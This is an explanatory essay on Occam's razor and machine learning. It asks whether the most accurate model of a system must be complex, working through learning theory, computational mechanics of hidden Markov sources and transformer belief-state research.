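# Must the most accurate model of a system be complex? Occam's razor, simplicity and prediction in machine learning

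## What accuracy and simplicity mean, and the three claims at issue

Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, a simpler theory is preferable to a more complicated one. It is named after William of Ockham, a medieval friar and philosopher who wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". Scientists still learn the principle in their training, and many statistical methods for choosing between models include a penalty for complexity. Yet some of the most accurate predictive models now in use are very large. Large language models, which predict text, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, have millions or billions of parameters, the numbers that a computer adjusts to fit a model to data. The systems they predict may be too intricate for any small model to predict as accurately, or equally accurate small models may exist but be harder to find.

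*Ockham's Razor* (Sober, 2026) traces the principle back from Ockham to Aristotle's maxim that nature does nothing in vain, and forward to Isaac Newton, who defended it in an unpublished manuscript on the grounds that God created the laws of nature. Without appealing to God, it is harder to justify preferring a simple theory. In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler equations a higher probability before seeing any data. The philosopher Karl Popper later objected that simpler theories are often less probable. A straight line is a parabola whose squared term is zero, so "the relationship is a straight line" can never be more probable than "the relationship is a parabola, possibly with a squared term of zero".

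The statistician Cosma Shalizi writes in his notebook *Occam's Razor* (2016) that experience flatly contradicts any hope that the truth is simple. He prefers the philosopher Kevin Kelly's defence of the razor as advice about how to search, which holds that people who stick to the simplest theory compatible with the evidence reach the truth more directly. Shalizi adds that the proofs so far depend on somewhat unconvincing definitions of "complexity" and "faster".

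In machine learning the argument has mostly been about prediction. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos pointed out in 1999 that people in the field were using the name "Occam's razor" for two principles. The first is that if two models predict new cases equally well, we should take the simpler, because simplicity is worth having for its own sake. The second is that if two models fit the existing data equally well, we should take the simpler, because it will probably predict new cases better. Domingos accepted the first, which he thought was essentially a preference for models that people can understand. He rejected the second, both as a universal principle and as a rule of thumb.

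Others have defended that link. In *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper*, Esmeir and Markovitch (2007) took many real-world datasets, sampled from the many decision trees (flowcharts of questions) that fit each one, and reported evidence for the razor. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) argues that accepting a somewhat worse fit in exchange for simplicity can provide guarantees about prediction even if the truth is not simple. Those guarantees concern capacity, meaning how flexibly a whole class of models can fit arbitrary data.

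### What it means for a model to be accurate

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of a shopper at the Groningen market who wants to tell from a mango's colour and softness whether it will be good. A model is any rule that turns those two measurements into an answer. The mangoes the shopper has already bought and tasted are the training data. Other mangoes, kept aside to check the finished rule, are the test data.

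The expected error of a rule h is the probability that it misclassifies a randomly picked mango, L(h) = P[h(X) ≠ Y], where X is the mango's measurements and Y is its true label. Nobody knows the whole population of mangoes, so this probability has to be estimated from the error on test data. Error on the training data is a much worse estimate, because a rule that lists every mango already tasted makes no mistakes on those mangoes but is useless for new ones. The difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data is the generalization gap.

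If 70% of the mangoes with a particular colour and softness are good, the best prediction for them is "good". It will be wrong 30% of the time however clever the shopper is, because colour and softness do not fully determine whether a mango is good. Averaging the best prediction's error rate over every combination of colour and softness, weighted by how common each combination is, gives the irreducible error, which is the lowest expected error that any model with these inputs could achieve. A model that reaches it is a maximally accurate model, which statisticians call the Bayes optimal classifier.

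A system therefore has no single most accurate model, because the best one depends on the inputs, the target and the scoring rule. If the shopper could also smell the fruit, for example, the irreducible error might fall and the best rule might become more complicated.

A litre of air shows how much the choice of target can matter. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, predicts its pressure from the amount of gas, the temperature and the volume. Real gases depart slightly from this law, so it is close to the maximally accurate model but not quite there. The litre also holds more than 10²² molecules, and no comparably short law gives their positions. Given only the temperature and volume, the best forecast for any one molecule is that it could be anywhere in the container, which is a very simple model with a very large irreducible error. To do better, a forecaster would need the position and velocity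 of every molecule as inputs, and then have to follow the molecules through their collisions.

Pressure has a short law because the details average out. In *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*, Winsberg similarly attributes the success of Newton's laws to what physicists call scale separation, which lets an astronomer predict a planet's orbit without tracking its atoms.

The scoring rule also affects how complex the most accurate model must be, though this is easier to overlook. Imagine that every mango on the stall is more likely good than bad, but how much more likely depends in an intricate way on its colour and softness. If only wrong answers count, no model is more accurate than one that always says "good". If the shopper instead has to state a probability for each mango, with a larger penalty the lower the probability given to the actual outcome, the best model has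 to reproduce the whole pattern.

Accuracy in this sense also differs from truth. Shalizi notes in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* that, with limited data, a model known to be wrong can predict better than the right one, for instance when the right one has too many quantities to estimate.

### Measures of simplicity, and how they disagree

*Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) sorts the many notions of a simple model into two families. Parsimony by components means having few meaningful parts, such as variables, causes or rules. An example is Noam Chomsky's proposal that a small set of grammatical rules underlies all human languages. Parsimony by constraints means being able to fit only a narrow range of possible data. The hypothesis that a new drug has no effect is parsimonious in this sense because almost any result would contradict it,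 whereas the hypothesis that the drug has some effect, good or bad, of some size fits nearly every result.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains a justification for parsimony by constraints that comes from probability theory. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible observations, so it gives less to the one that occurs. Suppose a rigid model allows ten outcomes and a flexible one allows a thousand, and each treats its outcomes as equally likely. If the actual outcome is one of the ten, the rigid model gave it a probability of 1 in 10 and the flexible one 1 in 1,000, so the evidence favours the rigid model by a hundred to one. If the outcome falls outside the ten, the rigid model is ruled out. The argument favours a model for making narrow predictions that prove correct, not directly for having few parts.

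The two kinds of parsimony often go together, because adding a variable to a regression also adds an adjustable number, which lets the model fit more patterns. But a model can have many parts and still fit few patterns if the parts are not adjustable. Dubova and colleagues give the example of quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and charged particles, which is complex by components because it posits many of them, but parsimonious by constraints because it makes extremely precise predictions.

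The reverse case is a curve with one parameter that can trace an elephant. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, shows how to build one that passes, to any desired precision, through every point of any dataset at all:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

Here x is the position of a point in the list (0, 1, 2 and so on), τ is the number of binary digits of precision per point, and α is the only parameter. Boué first builds a cruder version, which is easier to follow. Suppose the data are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5. In binary, to two digits, these are .11, .01 and .10. Joined end to end, they make the number .110110, which is 0.84375 in decimal. Its first two digits give the first data point. Multiplying by four moves the digits two places to the left, and dropping the whole-number part leaves .0110, which starts with the second data point. Repeating this leaves .10, the third. The sine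 formula does the same with a smooth curve.

The parameter α therefore encodes the whole dataset. For 1,000 points at eight binary digits each, Boué calculates that α needs about 2,400 decimal digits, far more than ordinary computer arithmetic can hold. The curve doesn't compress the data or help predict the next point, and counting parameters reveals none of this.

Description length, the number of bits needed to write a model down in a fixed language, detects the trick because it counts the digits of α. Its theoretical ideal is Kolmogorov complexity, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string and then halts. The weakness of any such measure is that it depends on the language chosen. For example, the equation of a unit circle is x² + y² = 1 in ordinary coordinates and r = 1 in polar ones.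 Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that whether an individual model is simple depends on the encoding, since one can always choose an encoding that makes a favoured hypothesis short.

That is right, but how much it matters depends on the sizes involved. Changing the programming language changes a string's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, which depends on the two languages and not on the string. The constant can exceed the difference in complexity between two short formulas, but it probably won't exceed the difference between a one-line law and a network whose parameters take up billions of bits, unless somebody contrives a language with the network already built in.

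Two more practical measures are memory and running time. Dubova and colleagues cite the example of predicting next week's flu-related doctor visits from the latest figure alone, which requires remembering only one number. Running time can conflict with the other measures. Some models with few parts are so slow to compute that scientists train a large neural network to imitate them and use the faster network instead. Dubova and colleagues describe one that replaces simulations of the chemical master equation, which governs random reactions among molecules. The equation has a far shorter description, but the network has a far shorter running time, so which is simpler depends on the measure.

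### Why random data do not need a complex model

A fair coin shows the difference between the complexity of data and the complexity of the best model for predicting them. If you toss the coin 1,000 times and write down the results as a string of bits, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string will reproduce it, because there are too few short programs to cover all the possible strings. Finzi and colleagues state that the chance that a random string of n bits has a program of n − c bits or fewer is below 2^(−c), so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, a record of coin tosses is therefore about as complex as a string of its length can be.

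The most accurate model of the next toss is nevertheless trivial. It always gives heads a probability of one half, regardless of past tosses. As Shalizi writes in a review of the textbook *Introduction to Econophysics*, "To model coin-tossing, toss a coin." A far larger model that stored all 1,000 results would make no errors on the training data but would still be wrong about half the time on the next thousand tosses.

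A model's complexity should be measured by the size of the predictor, excluding the noise. *Statistical Measures of Complexity* (1997) distinguishes Kolmogorov complexity, which accounts for every bit of an object, random or not, from statistical complexity, which discounts the randomness and counts only the regularities. A system can therefore look very messy and still have a very small best model, provided that the mess is noise.

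The most accurate model of a system can depend on how much computing time is available. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string of bits. Cryptographers believe that good generators exist, meaning ones for which no feasible procedure can predict the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss without the seed. With unlimited time, a forecaster could try every seed until one matched the bits so far and, given enough bits, predict the rest perfectly. For such a generator, the best model anyone can run therefore has a higher error than the best model with unlimited computation.

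### Three claims about large models

When people say that accurate models have to be complex, they may mean any of three things.

People who say that the most accurate model of a system must be complex may mean any of three things. They may mean that complexity is necessary in principle, so that no small model of the system is as accurate as possible for a fixed set of inputs, target and scoring rule. They may mean only that complexity is useful in practice, because we find accurate models by using large ones, even if a small model would do as well once found. Or they may mean that nobody can understand how an accurate model of the system works.

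These claims are logically separate. Dubova and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained a large model and then distilled it by training a small model to imitate it. The small model was as accurate as the large one, while small models that learned directly from the data did worse. The large model helped the researchers find an accurate small model but was unnecessary once they had it. Boué's curve has only one parameter, but studying that parameter would not teach a person anything about elephants.

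Sean Linehan's essay *Billion-Parameter Theories* (2026) is a current statement of the claim of necessity. Linehan observes that the great explanations of earlier science were short, such as F = ma and PV = nRT, and argues that people wrongly assumed the same tools would work for everything. He considers a large language model a theory of human language use because it is far smaller than what it represents, loses detail, and supports predictions. He expects such theories to remain large and specific to their domains, writing, "The theory of this economy or this climate will always be vast." But he suggests that the minimal architecture that can learn to represent any complex system might be compact and universal.

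With the word "always", the essay makes a claim about principle as well as practice, and the success of language models is not enough by itself to establish the claim about principle. Large models have worked where small ones failed, which is good evidence that large models are useful, but a much smaller model that nobody has found might predict as well.

Linehan's compact layer also raises a difficulty about what "vast" means. A program that contains the architecture, the training procedure, the training data and the random choices made during training can regenerate a network's parameters, so the network's shortest description can't be much longer than that program. AlphaZero learned to play board games at a superhuman level with no human data, and Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules of the games and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, though the resulting models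 are large. AlphaZero's network may therefore have a short description, even though it took a long computation to produce. A program that regenerates a language model has to include the text the model learned from, so it is long unless that text compresses a great deal. The claim of necessity looks much stronger for models whose content has to come from outside data than for models whose content can be computed from short rules.

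A proof that every maximally accurate model of a system needs at least a certain number of bits, or a certain amount of memory, would establish that complexity is necessary for that system. Weaker support would come from showing that the target depends on a great many separate facts, none of which follows from the others. Winsberg gives a related reason for proteins, whose shape depends on atoms, bonds and surrounding fluid all acting at roughly the same scale, so that little averages out. This makes a counterpart to the gas law unlikely, though it doesn't exclude a short rule of some other sort. One small model with error equal to the irreducible error would refute the claim of necessity, whereas a long run of failures to find one only makes the claim more plausible. "Small" here has to mean small in bits, because a single parameter can encode a whole dataset.

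Researchers test the claim about usefulness by fitting large and small models with the same data and comparable effort, then comparing their errors on test data. The claim holds for that system if the large model has the lower error, even if it then yields an equally accurate small one. If a small model fitted directly is just as accurate, the claim fails for that system, and so does the statistician Leo Breiman's claim that accuracy and simplicity conflict.

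The claim about understanding concerns whether a person can understand an accurate model, which accuracy on test data does not measure. If the model is interpretable, such as a short scorecard or a small decision tree, a person can follow its workings directly. If it is large, it might come with a faithful explanation, one that matches what the model computes. An accurate model of either kind would count against the claim. The claim would gain support if every interpretable model of the system were less accurate than the best models, and if every explanation of the accurate models either was nearly as long as the model or failed to predict its output on new inputs.

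A model's size alone is a poor guide to how easy it is to understand. Dubova and colleagues mention a computational model of working memory with thousands of simulated neurons that is hard to understand neuron by neuron but much easier to understand at the level of brain areas. They also cite an experiment in which academic economists drew faulty conclusions from a linear regression with a single variable and did not notice their mistakes.

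## A two-state random source whose best predictor needs infinitely many states

Even a simple random source can provably require unlimited memory to predict as accurately as possible. One such source has two internal states and rules that fit in two sentences, but every maximally accurate predictor of it needs infinitely many states.

The Simple Nonunifilar Source is a hidden Markov model with two internal states, A and B. At each step, a hidden Markov model emits a symbol and either stays in its current state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. From A, the source always emits a 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. From B, it either emits a 1 and stays in B or emits a 0 and returns to A, again with equal probability.

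"Nonunifilar" means that the current state and the emitted symbol do not always determine the next state. After emitting a 1 from A, the source may be in either state. After emitting a 0, it is always in A, so an observer knows its state after each 0 but becomes uncertain again at the next 1.

### The best forecast after n ones

Suppose that n ones have followed the last 0. Just after that 0 the source was in A. It may have stayed in A ever since, which has probability (1/2)ⁿ because it involves n choices at even odds. Or it may have moved to B at the first step, or the second, or any later one up to the nth, and stayed there. Each of those n histories also involves n choices at even odds, so each also has probability (1/2)ⁿ. That makes n + 1 equally likely histories, and in n of them the source is now in B. Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of the evidence under each possibility into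 a probability for each possibility, therefore gives

P(source is in B | n ones) = n / (n + 1)

The source emits a 0 only from B, and then only half the time, so

P(next symbol is 0 | n ones) = n / (2(n + 1))

The chance of a 0 is zero immediately after a 0, 1/4 after one 1, 1/3 after two, 3/8 after three and 2/5 after four. It keeps rising towards one half without reaching it, so each number of 1s since the last 0 gives a different forecast. Nothing before the last 0 affects the forecast, because each 0 returns the source to A.

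Two histories belong to the same predictive state if they give the same forecast of the whole future. Most researchers call these groups of histories causal states. In *Generative Sequence Modeling for Infinite Memory Processes via Predictive States*, Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi (2026) use "predictive" to avoid confusion with cause and effect, and note that researchers have independently reinvented the idea many times since the 1970s. A fair coin has one predictive state, since every history gives the same forecast. A source that alternates between 0 and 1 has two. The Simple Nonunifilar Source has one for every value of n.

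The predictive states, together with the rules for moving between them as symbols arrive, form a predictor called the epsilon-machine. In *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States*, Crutchfield and Shalizi give short proofs that no predictor using the same history forecasts better, and that no equally good predictor is smaller. The epsilon-machine forecasts as well as possible because the predictive state keeps everything in the history that bears on the future. A predictor that merged histories from two different predictive states would have to make the same forecast for both, and that forecast would be wrong for at least one of them. An equally accurate predictor can therefore divide the predictive states more finely but can't merge them, so it can't be smaller.

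For the two-state source, a predictor with a thousand states, or any other finite number, must eventually treat two different counts alike and so give a wrong probability after at least one of them.

The number of hidden states in a source does not determine how many states its best predictor needs. Crutchfield and Shalizi describe a source with three hidden states arranged in a ring. At each step it either emits a 0 and stays in the same state or emits a 1 and moves to the next, with equal probability. Its output is a sequence of fair coin tosses, so its best predictor needs only one state.

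A predictor with infinitely many states can need little memory on average. The two-state source spends a share (n + 1)/2ⁿ⁺² of its time at count n, or 1/4, 1/4, 3/16, 1/8 and so on. The count is ten or more only about once in 170 symbols. The statistical complexity of a source is the average number of bits needed to record its current predictive state, or −Σ pₙ log₂ pₙ, where pₙ is the share of time spent in state n. For this source it is about 2.71 bits. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) reports the same figure and notes that calculating from the two hidden states would give an underestimate of 1 bit.

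### The price of a simpler predictor

As with the mangoes, a forecaster scored only on right and wrong answers loses nothing by ignoring the details. The chance of a 0 never exceeds one half, so the best answer is always "1", which is wrong a quarter of the time.

The infinite-state predictor is necessary only when the forecaster has to state probabilities. Under the usual scoring rule, a forecaster who gave the actual symbol probability p incurs a loss of −log₂ p bits. The lowest average loss any predictor can achieve, the irreducible error, is the source's entropy rate. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2025) describes the epsilon-machine as the unique smallest model that predicts optimally.

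The natural way to simplify is to cap the count. A two-state predictor, for example, remembers only whether the last symbol was a 0. If it was, the next symbol is certain to be a 1, and the forecast costs nothing. That happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise the best forecast gives a 0 a probability of 1/3, which costs 0.918 bits on average. The overall cost is three quarters of that, or 0.689 bits per symbol. The same calculation for other caps gives:

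| Predictive states | Counts told apart | Average memory (bits) | Cost (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 0.8113 |
| 2 | 0; 1 or more | 0.81 | 0.6887 |
| 3 | 0; 1; 2 or more | 1.50 | 0.6800 |
| 4 | 0; 1; 2; 3 or more | 1.98 | 0.6784 |
| Infinitely many | all | 2.71 | 0.6779 |

Giving the predictor a second state removes about 92% of the avoidable loss. With three states it is within about a third of a percent of the optimum, and all the remaining states together would reduce the loss by only another 0.002 bits per symbol. Anyone trying to save memory would probably stop at three or four states.

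An almost fair coin shows how little a required bit of memory can improve prediction. *Towards Quantifying Complexity with Quantum Mechanics* (Tan, Terno and colleagues, 2014) considers a coin in a box that someone jolts at each step, so that it may turn over. If it turns over exactly half the time, the past doesn't help predict the next outcome, and the statistical complexity is zero. At any other rate, however close to half, the best predictor has to remember which side was up, and the statistical complexity jumps to one bit. If the coin turns over 51% of the time, forgetting that bit increases the uncertainty about each outcome by only about 0.0003 bits. The paper shows that a predictor with quantum memory can store less, and that the amount it stores falls smoothly to zero as the coin becomes fair.

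Producing a sequence can also take less memory than predicting it. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) finds the smallest generators for a family of simple sources that includes this coin. The difference between the memory needed to predict and to generate is largest when the output is nearly random.

The number of states the best predictor needs also depends on how the system is measured. Crutchfield and Shalizi obtain a source equivalent to the two-state one from the logistic map, a standard example of chaos in which a number x between 0 and 1 is replaced at each step by 4x(1 − x). If an instrument prints a 0 when x is above about 0.854 and a 1 otherwise, its output has exactly the statistics of the two-state source, so the best predictor needs infinitely many states. If the threshold is 0.5 instead, the same short equation produces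 a sequence of fair coin tosses, and the best predictor needs only one state.

### How common infinite predictors are

Like the two-state source, most processes need infinitely many predictive states, Marzen and Crutchfield (2017) state in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, citing earlier work by Crutchfield. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, describe infinite predictors as generic for sources with finitely many hidden states. Roughly, a hidden Markov model will have an infinite predictor unless its structure is special, for instance because each symbol reveals which hidden state the source has moved to. "Most" here refers to a space of mathematical models, not to the systems that scientists study, and the share of those that behave this way could be different.

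Unlike the two-state source, many of these sources have predictive states that cannot even be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Researchers often use the example of mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. It can move from any state to any other, and each state favours a different symbol. An observer's belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new symbol moves the point according to Bayes' rule. The reachable points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales, and different points give different forecasts.

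For sources like this the statistical complexity is typically infinite, so Marzen and Crutchfield ask how fast a predictor has to grow as it approaches the optimum. They lay a grid of small boxes over the space of beliefs and treat all the beliefs in a box as one state. If the boxes have side ε, the number of boxes that contain any beliefs grows as (1/ε)ᴰ, where D is the fractal's box-counting dimension. Beliefs in the same box give similar forecasts, so the information about the future that the predictor loses shrinks at least roughly in proportion to ε. To reduce that loss to d, the number of states therefore has to grow no faster than

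number of states ~ (1/d)ᴰ

For one version of mess3, Marzen and Crutchfield estimate D at about 1.8. Cutting the loss tenfold then takes at most about 63 times as many states. Memory depends on the logarithm of the number of states, so the same improvement adds at most about six bits.

Marzen and Crutchfield compare this with the more familiar method of remembering the last L symbols, which follows a similar law with a different exponent. That exponent becomes very large if the source's distant past keeps affecting its future, even for some sources with only finitely many predictive states. A forecaster can use whichever method has the smaller exponent. The laws give upper limits on the number of states needed for small losses, so a better-designed predictor might need fewer. One step of the derivation rests on a plausibility argument instead of a full proof.

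The amount of data also limits how many states a modeller can justify. With T observations, the random error in measuring a predictor's loss is about 1/√T, so there is no point in adding states to remove a smaller loss. For the two-state source, the loss falls roughly exponentially as states are added, so the justified number should grow only as the logarithm of T. Marzen and Crutchfield confirmed this by fitting models to simulated data. Earlier, *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) fitted machines with one to five states to the same source and predicted that the estimated complexity would keep rising as the data grew. A modeller with a short record would therefore be right to choose a small model, even though the best possible predictor has infinitely many states.

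### An infinite predictor with a short description

The best predictor of the two-state source has infinitely many states, but its rules fit in a few lines. Let b be the forecaster's probability that the source is in B. After a 0, b becomes 0; after a 1, it becomes 1/(2 − b). The chance that the next symbol is a 0 is b/2.

This rule is Bayes' rule applied to two states. Starting from a 0, it gives b the values 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, which match the earlier formula. A program could equally well store the count of ones. A five-bit counter, which stops at 31, would reach its limit only about once in 130 million symbols.

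The same recipe works for any hidden Markov model. The forecaster holds a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. When a symbol arrives, the forecaster multiplies the list by that symbol's table, which gives the chance of emitting the symbol while moving from each state to each other state, then rescales the result to add up to one. The tables and this one instruction describe the predictor. For mess3, two numbers determine all the tables.

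Whether these sources require a complex model therefore depends on how we measure complexity. The most accurate predictor provably needs infinitely many states, but its description is very short. Having infinitely many states doesn't make it hard to understand, since anyone who can follow the rule for b can follow the whole model. This kind of infinity therefore doesn't support Linehan's expectation that theories of complex systems must be vast.

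We have the short description because we started with the source's rules. Someone who had only the output would have to discover that hidden states exist and how to update beliefs about them.

### What transformers learn from such sources

Transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, face that harder task. A transformer represents each position in a sequence as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them layer by layer before predicting the next symbol. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict the output of mess3. They calculated the belief that Bayes' rule gives after each input and looked for a linear map from the network's 64 activations to those beliefs. They found a plane in the space of activations on which the points formed the predicted fractal.

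A regression with 64 inputs could produce a pattern by chance, so Shai and colleagues fitted it on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest, where the fractal still appeared. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

A network that had learned only to forecast the next symbol would also show the fractal on mess3, because in mess3 that forecast already determines the belief. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a source that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 possible beliefs, and many of them give the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts further ahead. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-symbol forecasts poorly (R² = 0.31).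 The representations therefore contained information about symbols beyond the next one, though it was spread over several layers.

Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, whereas a transformer processes all the positions in a sequence in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a one-layer transformer handles this difference for mess3. Its attention mechanism, which combines information from earlier positions, starts from the belief held before any symbols are seen and adds a separate correction for each past symbol. In one version of the source, the weight of a correction falls by 45% with each further step into the past. The sum only approximates the Bayesian belief and traces a different fractal, which the next part of the network reshapes into nearly the right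 one.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues later ran five small sources side by side and merged their outputs into a single symbol at each step (*Transformers learn factored representations*, 2026). A joint belief about all five sources takes 242 numbers, but if the sources are independent, five separate beliefs hold the same information in ten. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations. Larger networks, which had room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results.

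The team then replaced some of the symbols with random ones. This makes the five beliefs depend on one another, so ten numbers are no longer enough for the best forecast. Within a few hundred training steps, the networks still settled into about ten dimensions, which gave a simple, slightly wrong model. When there was a lot of noise, they used more dimensions later in training and recovered some of the lost accuracy.

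Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, found that networks kept separate beliefs about two sources even when the sources continually influenced each other. When they replaced a network's belief about one source with a belief taken from a different sequence, its forecasts moved about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule prescribes for the new belief. The forecasts therefore depended partly on these beliefs, although the replacement did not work this way for every pair of sources. They also found that recording the output more coarsely can prevent the beliefs from separating and force the network to use more dimensions.

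All these networks were small and trained only on data from the sources themselves. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six pretrained language models with roughly two to nine billion parameters. Without further training, they prompted each model with 20,000 symbols from a hidden Markov model, using a separate prompt for each of 40 sources. They could read the correct beliefs from the activations with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the source. Altering the activations to match a different belief shifted the forecasts accordingly.

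The language models' forecasts were good but not optimal. One of the best-studied models was typically about as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five symbols. Balcells and colleagues also chose sources that the models could predict well, and they caution that a linear fit can suggest structure in the activations that the network does not really encode. In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the source and could calculate the right beliefs in advance, which nobody can do for a network trained on ordinary text.

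## Fitting a curve: what the classical theory says for simplicity

Researchers who train networks on hidden Markov models can generate as much data as they like, but most modellers have a limited number of noisy measurements. The classical argument for simplicity depends on that limit.

Suppose a quantity y depends on x through the cubic y = 10x³ − 5x. An experimenter who doesn't know this measures y at 21 evenly spaced values of x between −1 and 1, and each measurement includes a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The experimenter then fits polynomials of degree 1, 3 and 20, each time choosing the coefficients that make the average squared distance from the points as small as possible. Over many repetitions of the experiment, the average squared errors come out as follows:

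| Degree | Coefficients | Error on the 21 points | Error on new measurements at the same x | Approximation error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 21 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The irreducible error here is 1.0, all of it from the measurement noise.

The straight line underfits because it can't follow the bends of the cubic, so it does badly on old and new measurements alike. The degree-20 polynomial overfits. It has enough coefficients to pass through all 21 points, so it also fits their noise, which will be different in the next set of measurements. Each coefficient lets a curve follow a little more of the noise, which on average lowers the error on the old points by 1/21 and raises the error on new ones by the same amount.

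The table makes the degree-20 polynomial look more accurate than it is, because it covers only the positions where a measurement constrains the curve. Halfway between the first two points, the curve typically misses the true value by about 2,600 times the standard deviation of the noise.

The last two columns split the error on new measurements into two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best model in the class, here the best polynomial of that degree. The estimation error is the extra error from picking a model using limited data. A larger class usually has lower approximation error and higher estimation error.

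More data reduce only the estimation error. With 2,100 evenly spread measurements instead of 21, the estimation error of the degree-20 polynomial would fall to 0.01, but a straight line would still be unable to follow a curve. Overfitting is therefore a reason to use a simple model when data are scarce, but it is not evidence about how complex the most accurate model is.

### Why the size of the class matters

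The experimenter can measure the error only on the data in hand and needs to know how close it is to the expected error. If the curve was fixed in advance, the law of large numbers implies that the average error on a large sample will probably be close to the expected error. This reasoning doesn't apply to a curve chosen because it fits the sample well. If 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, on average about one of them will get all ten right, but that person can be expected to do no better than anyone else on the next ten.

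Statistical learning theory therefore uses a stronger condition, uniform convergence. It requires that, with high probability, every model in the class has a training error within a small margin ε of its expected error. The experimenter can then choose any model after seeing the data and still trust its training error to within ε. Sterkenburg calls this a "what you see is what you get" guarantee.

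The same condition makes it sensible to choose the model with the lowest training error. The best model in the class has a training error at most ε above its expected error. The chosen model's training error is no higher than the best model's, and its expected error is at most ε above its training error. Its expected error is therefore at most 2ε above the best model's.

For a finite class of yes-or-no rules, a short calculation gives the amount of data needed. The chance that a single rule's error on m examples differs from its expected error by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). With N rules, the chance that at least one of them is off by that much is at most N times as large. To keep it below δ, the experimenter needs

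m ≥ ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence, that means 738 examples for one rule, 2,120 for a thousand rules and 3,501 for a million. Doubling the number of rules adds only about 139 examples.

There are infinitely many polynomials of any degree, so this formula doesn't apply to them directly. The theory instead considers how many ways a class can label a set of points. A curve can act as a classifier by separating the points above it from the points below it. If two points have different values of x, a straight line can pass above both, below both, or above either one and below the other, so lines can produce all four possible labellings. Statisticians say that the class of lines shatters the two points.

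Lines can't shatter three points. If the middle point lies on or above the segment joining the outer two, no line can pass above the middle point and below both of the others. If it lies below the segment, no line can pass below the middle point and above both of the others.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures the capacity of a class by the size of the largest set of points it can shatter. If points above a curve always get one label and points below it the other, lines have a VC dimension of 2, cubics 4 and degree-20 polynomials 21. (Textbooks usually give 3 for lines in a plane, because they allow either label on either side of the line.) The class of all polynomials has an infinite VC dimension. So does the family of curves sin(αx), although α is its only adjustable number.

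The central theorem of the field is that a class has uniform convergence if and only if its VC dimension is finite. With m examples, the margin is roughly proportional to

√((VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / m)

*The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) reproduces a version of the guarantee with explicit constants for data without noise. In this version, about 2,200 examples are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that any cubic that classifies them all correctly has an error of at most 10%. For a polynomial of degree 20, about 11,800 examples are enough. These guarantees are pessimistic because they hold for every possible distribution of data, and much smaller samples often do well in practice.

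The theorem limits the generalization gap of a class. It doesn't imply that the truth is simple, or that a model from a simple class will be accurate. The straight line has a small gap, 3.9 against 4.1, and is still the worst of the three models. Because the gap is small, the experimenter can tell from the line's training error that the line is bad. The degree-20 polynomial's training error of zero doesn't show how well it predicts.

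### Trading fit for simplicity

An experimenter who doesn't know which degree to use can let the data help decide. In structural risk minimization, a method due to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, the experimenter lists a series of classes before seeing the data, such as polynomials of degree 1, then up to degree 2, and so on. Each class gets a weight w, and the weights add up to at most one. The experimenter then picks the curve with the lowest value of

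training error + c√((VC dimension + ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)) / m)

where c is a constant and the VC dimension is that of the smallest class on the list containing the curve. A degree-20 polynomial wins only if it fits better by more than the difference in penalties, and that difference shrinks as the data grow.

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) uses a different penalty. It adds to the training error the amount by which that error is expected to understate the error on new data. If the noise is known to have a variance of 1, the AIC score is the sum of squared errors plus twice the number of coefficients, and the lowest score is best. In the example, the average scores are about 85 for the line, 25 for the cubic and 42 for degree 20.

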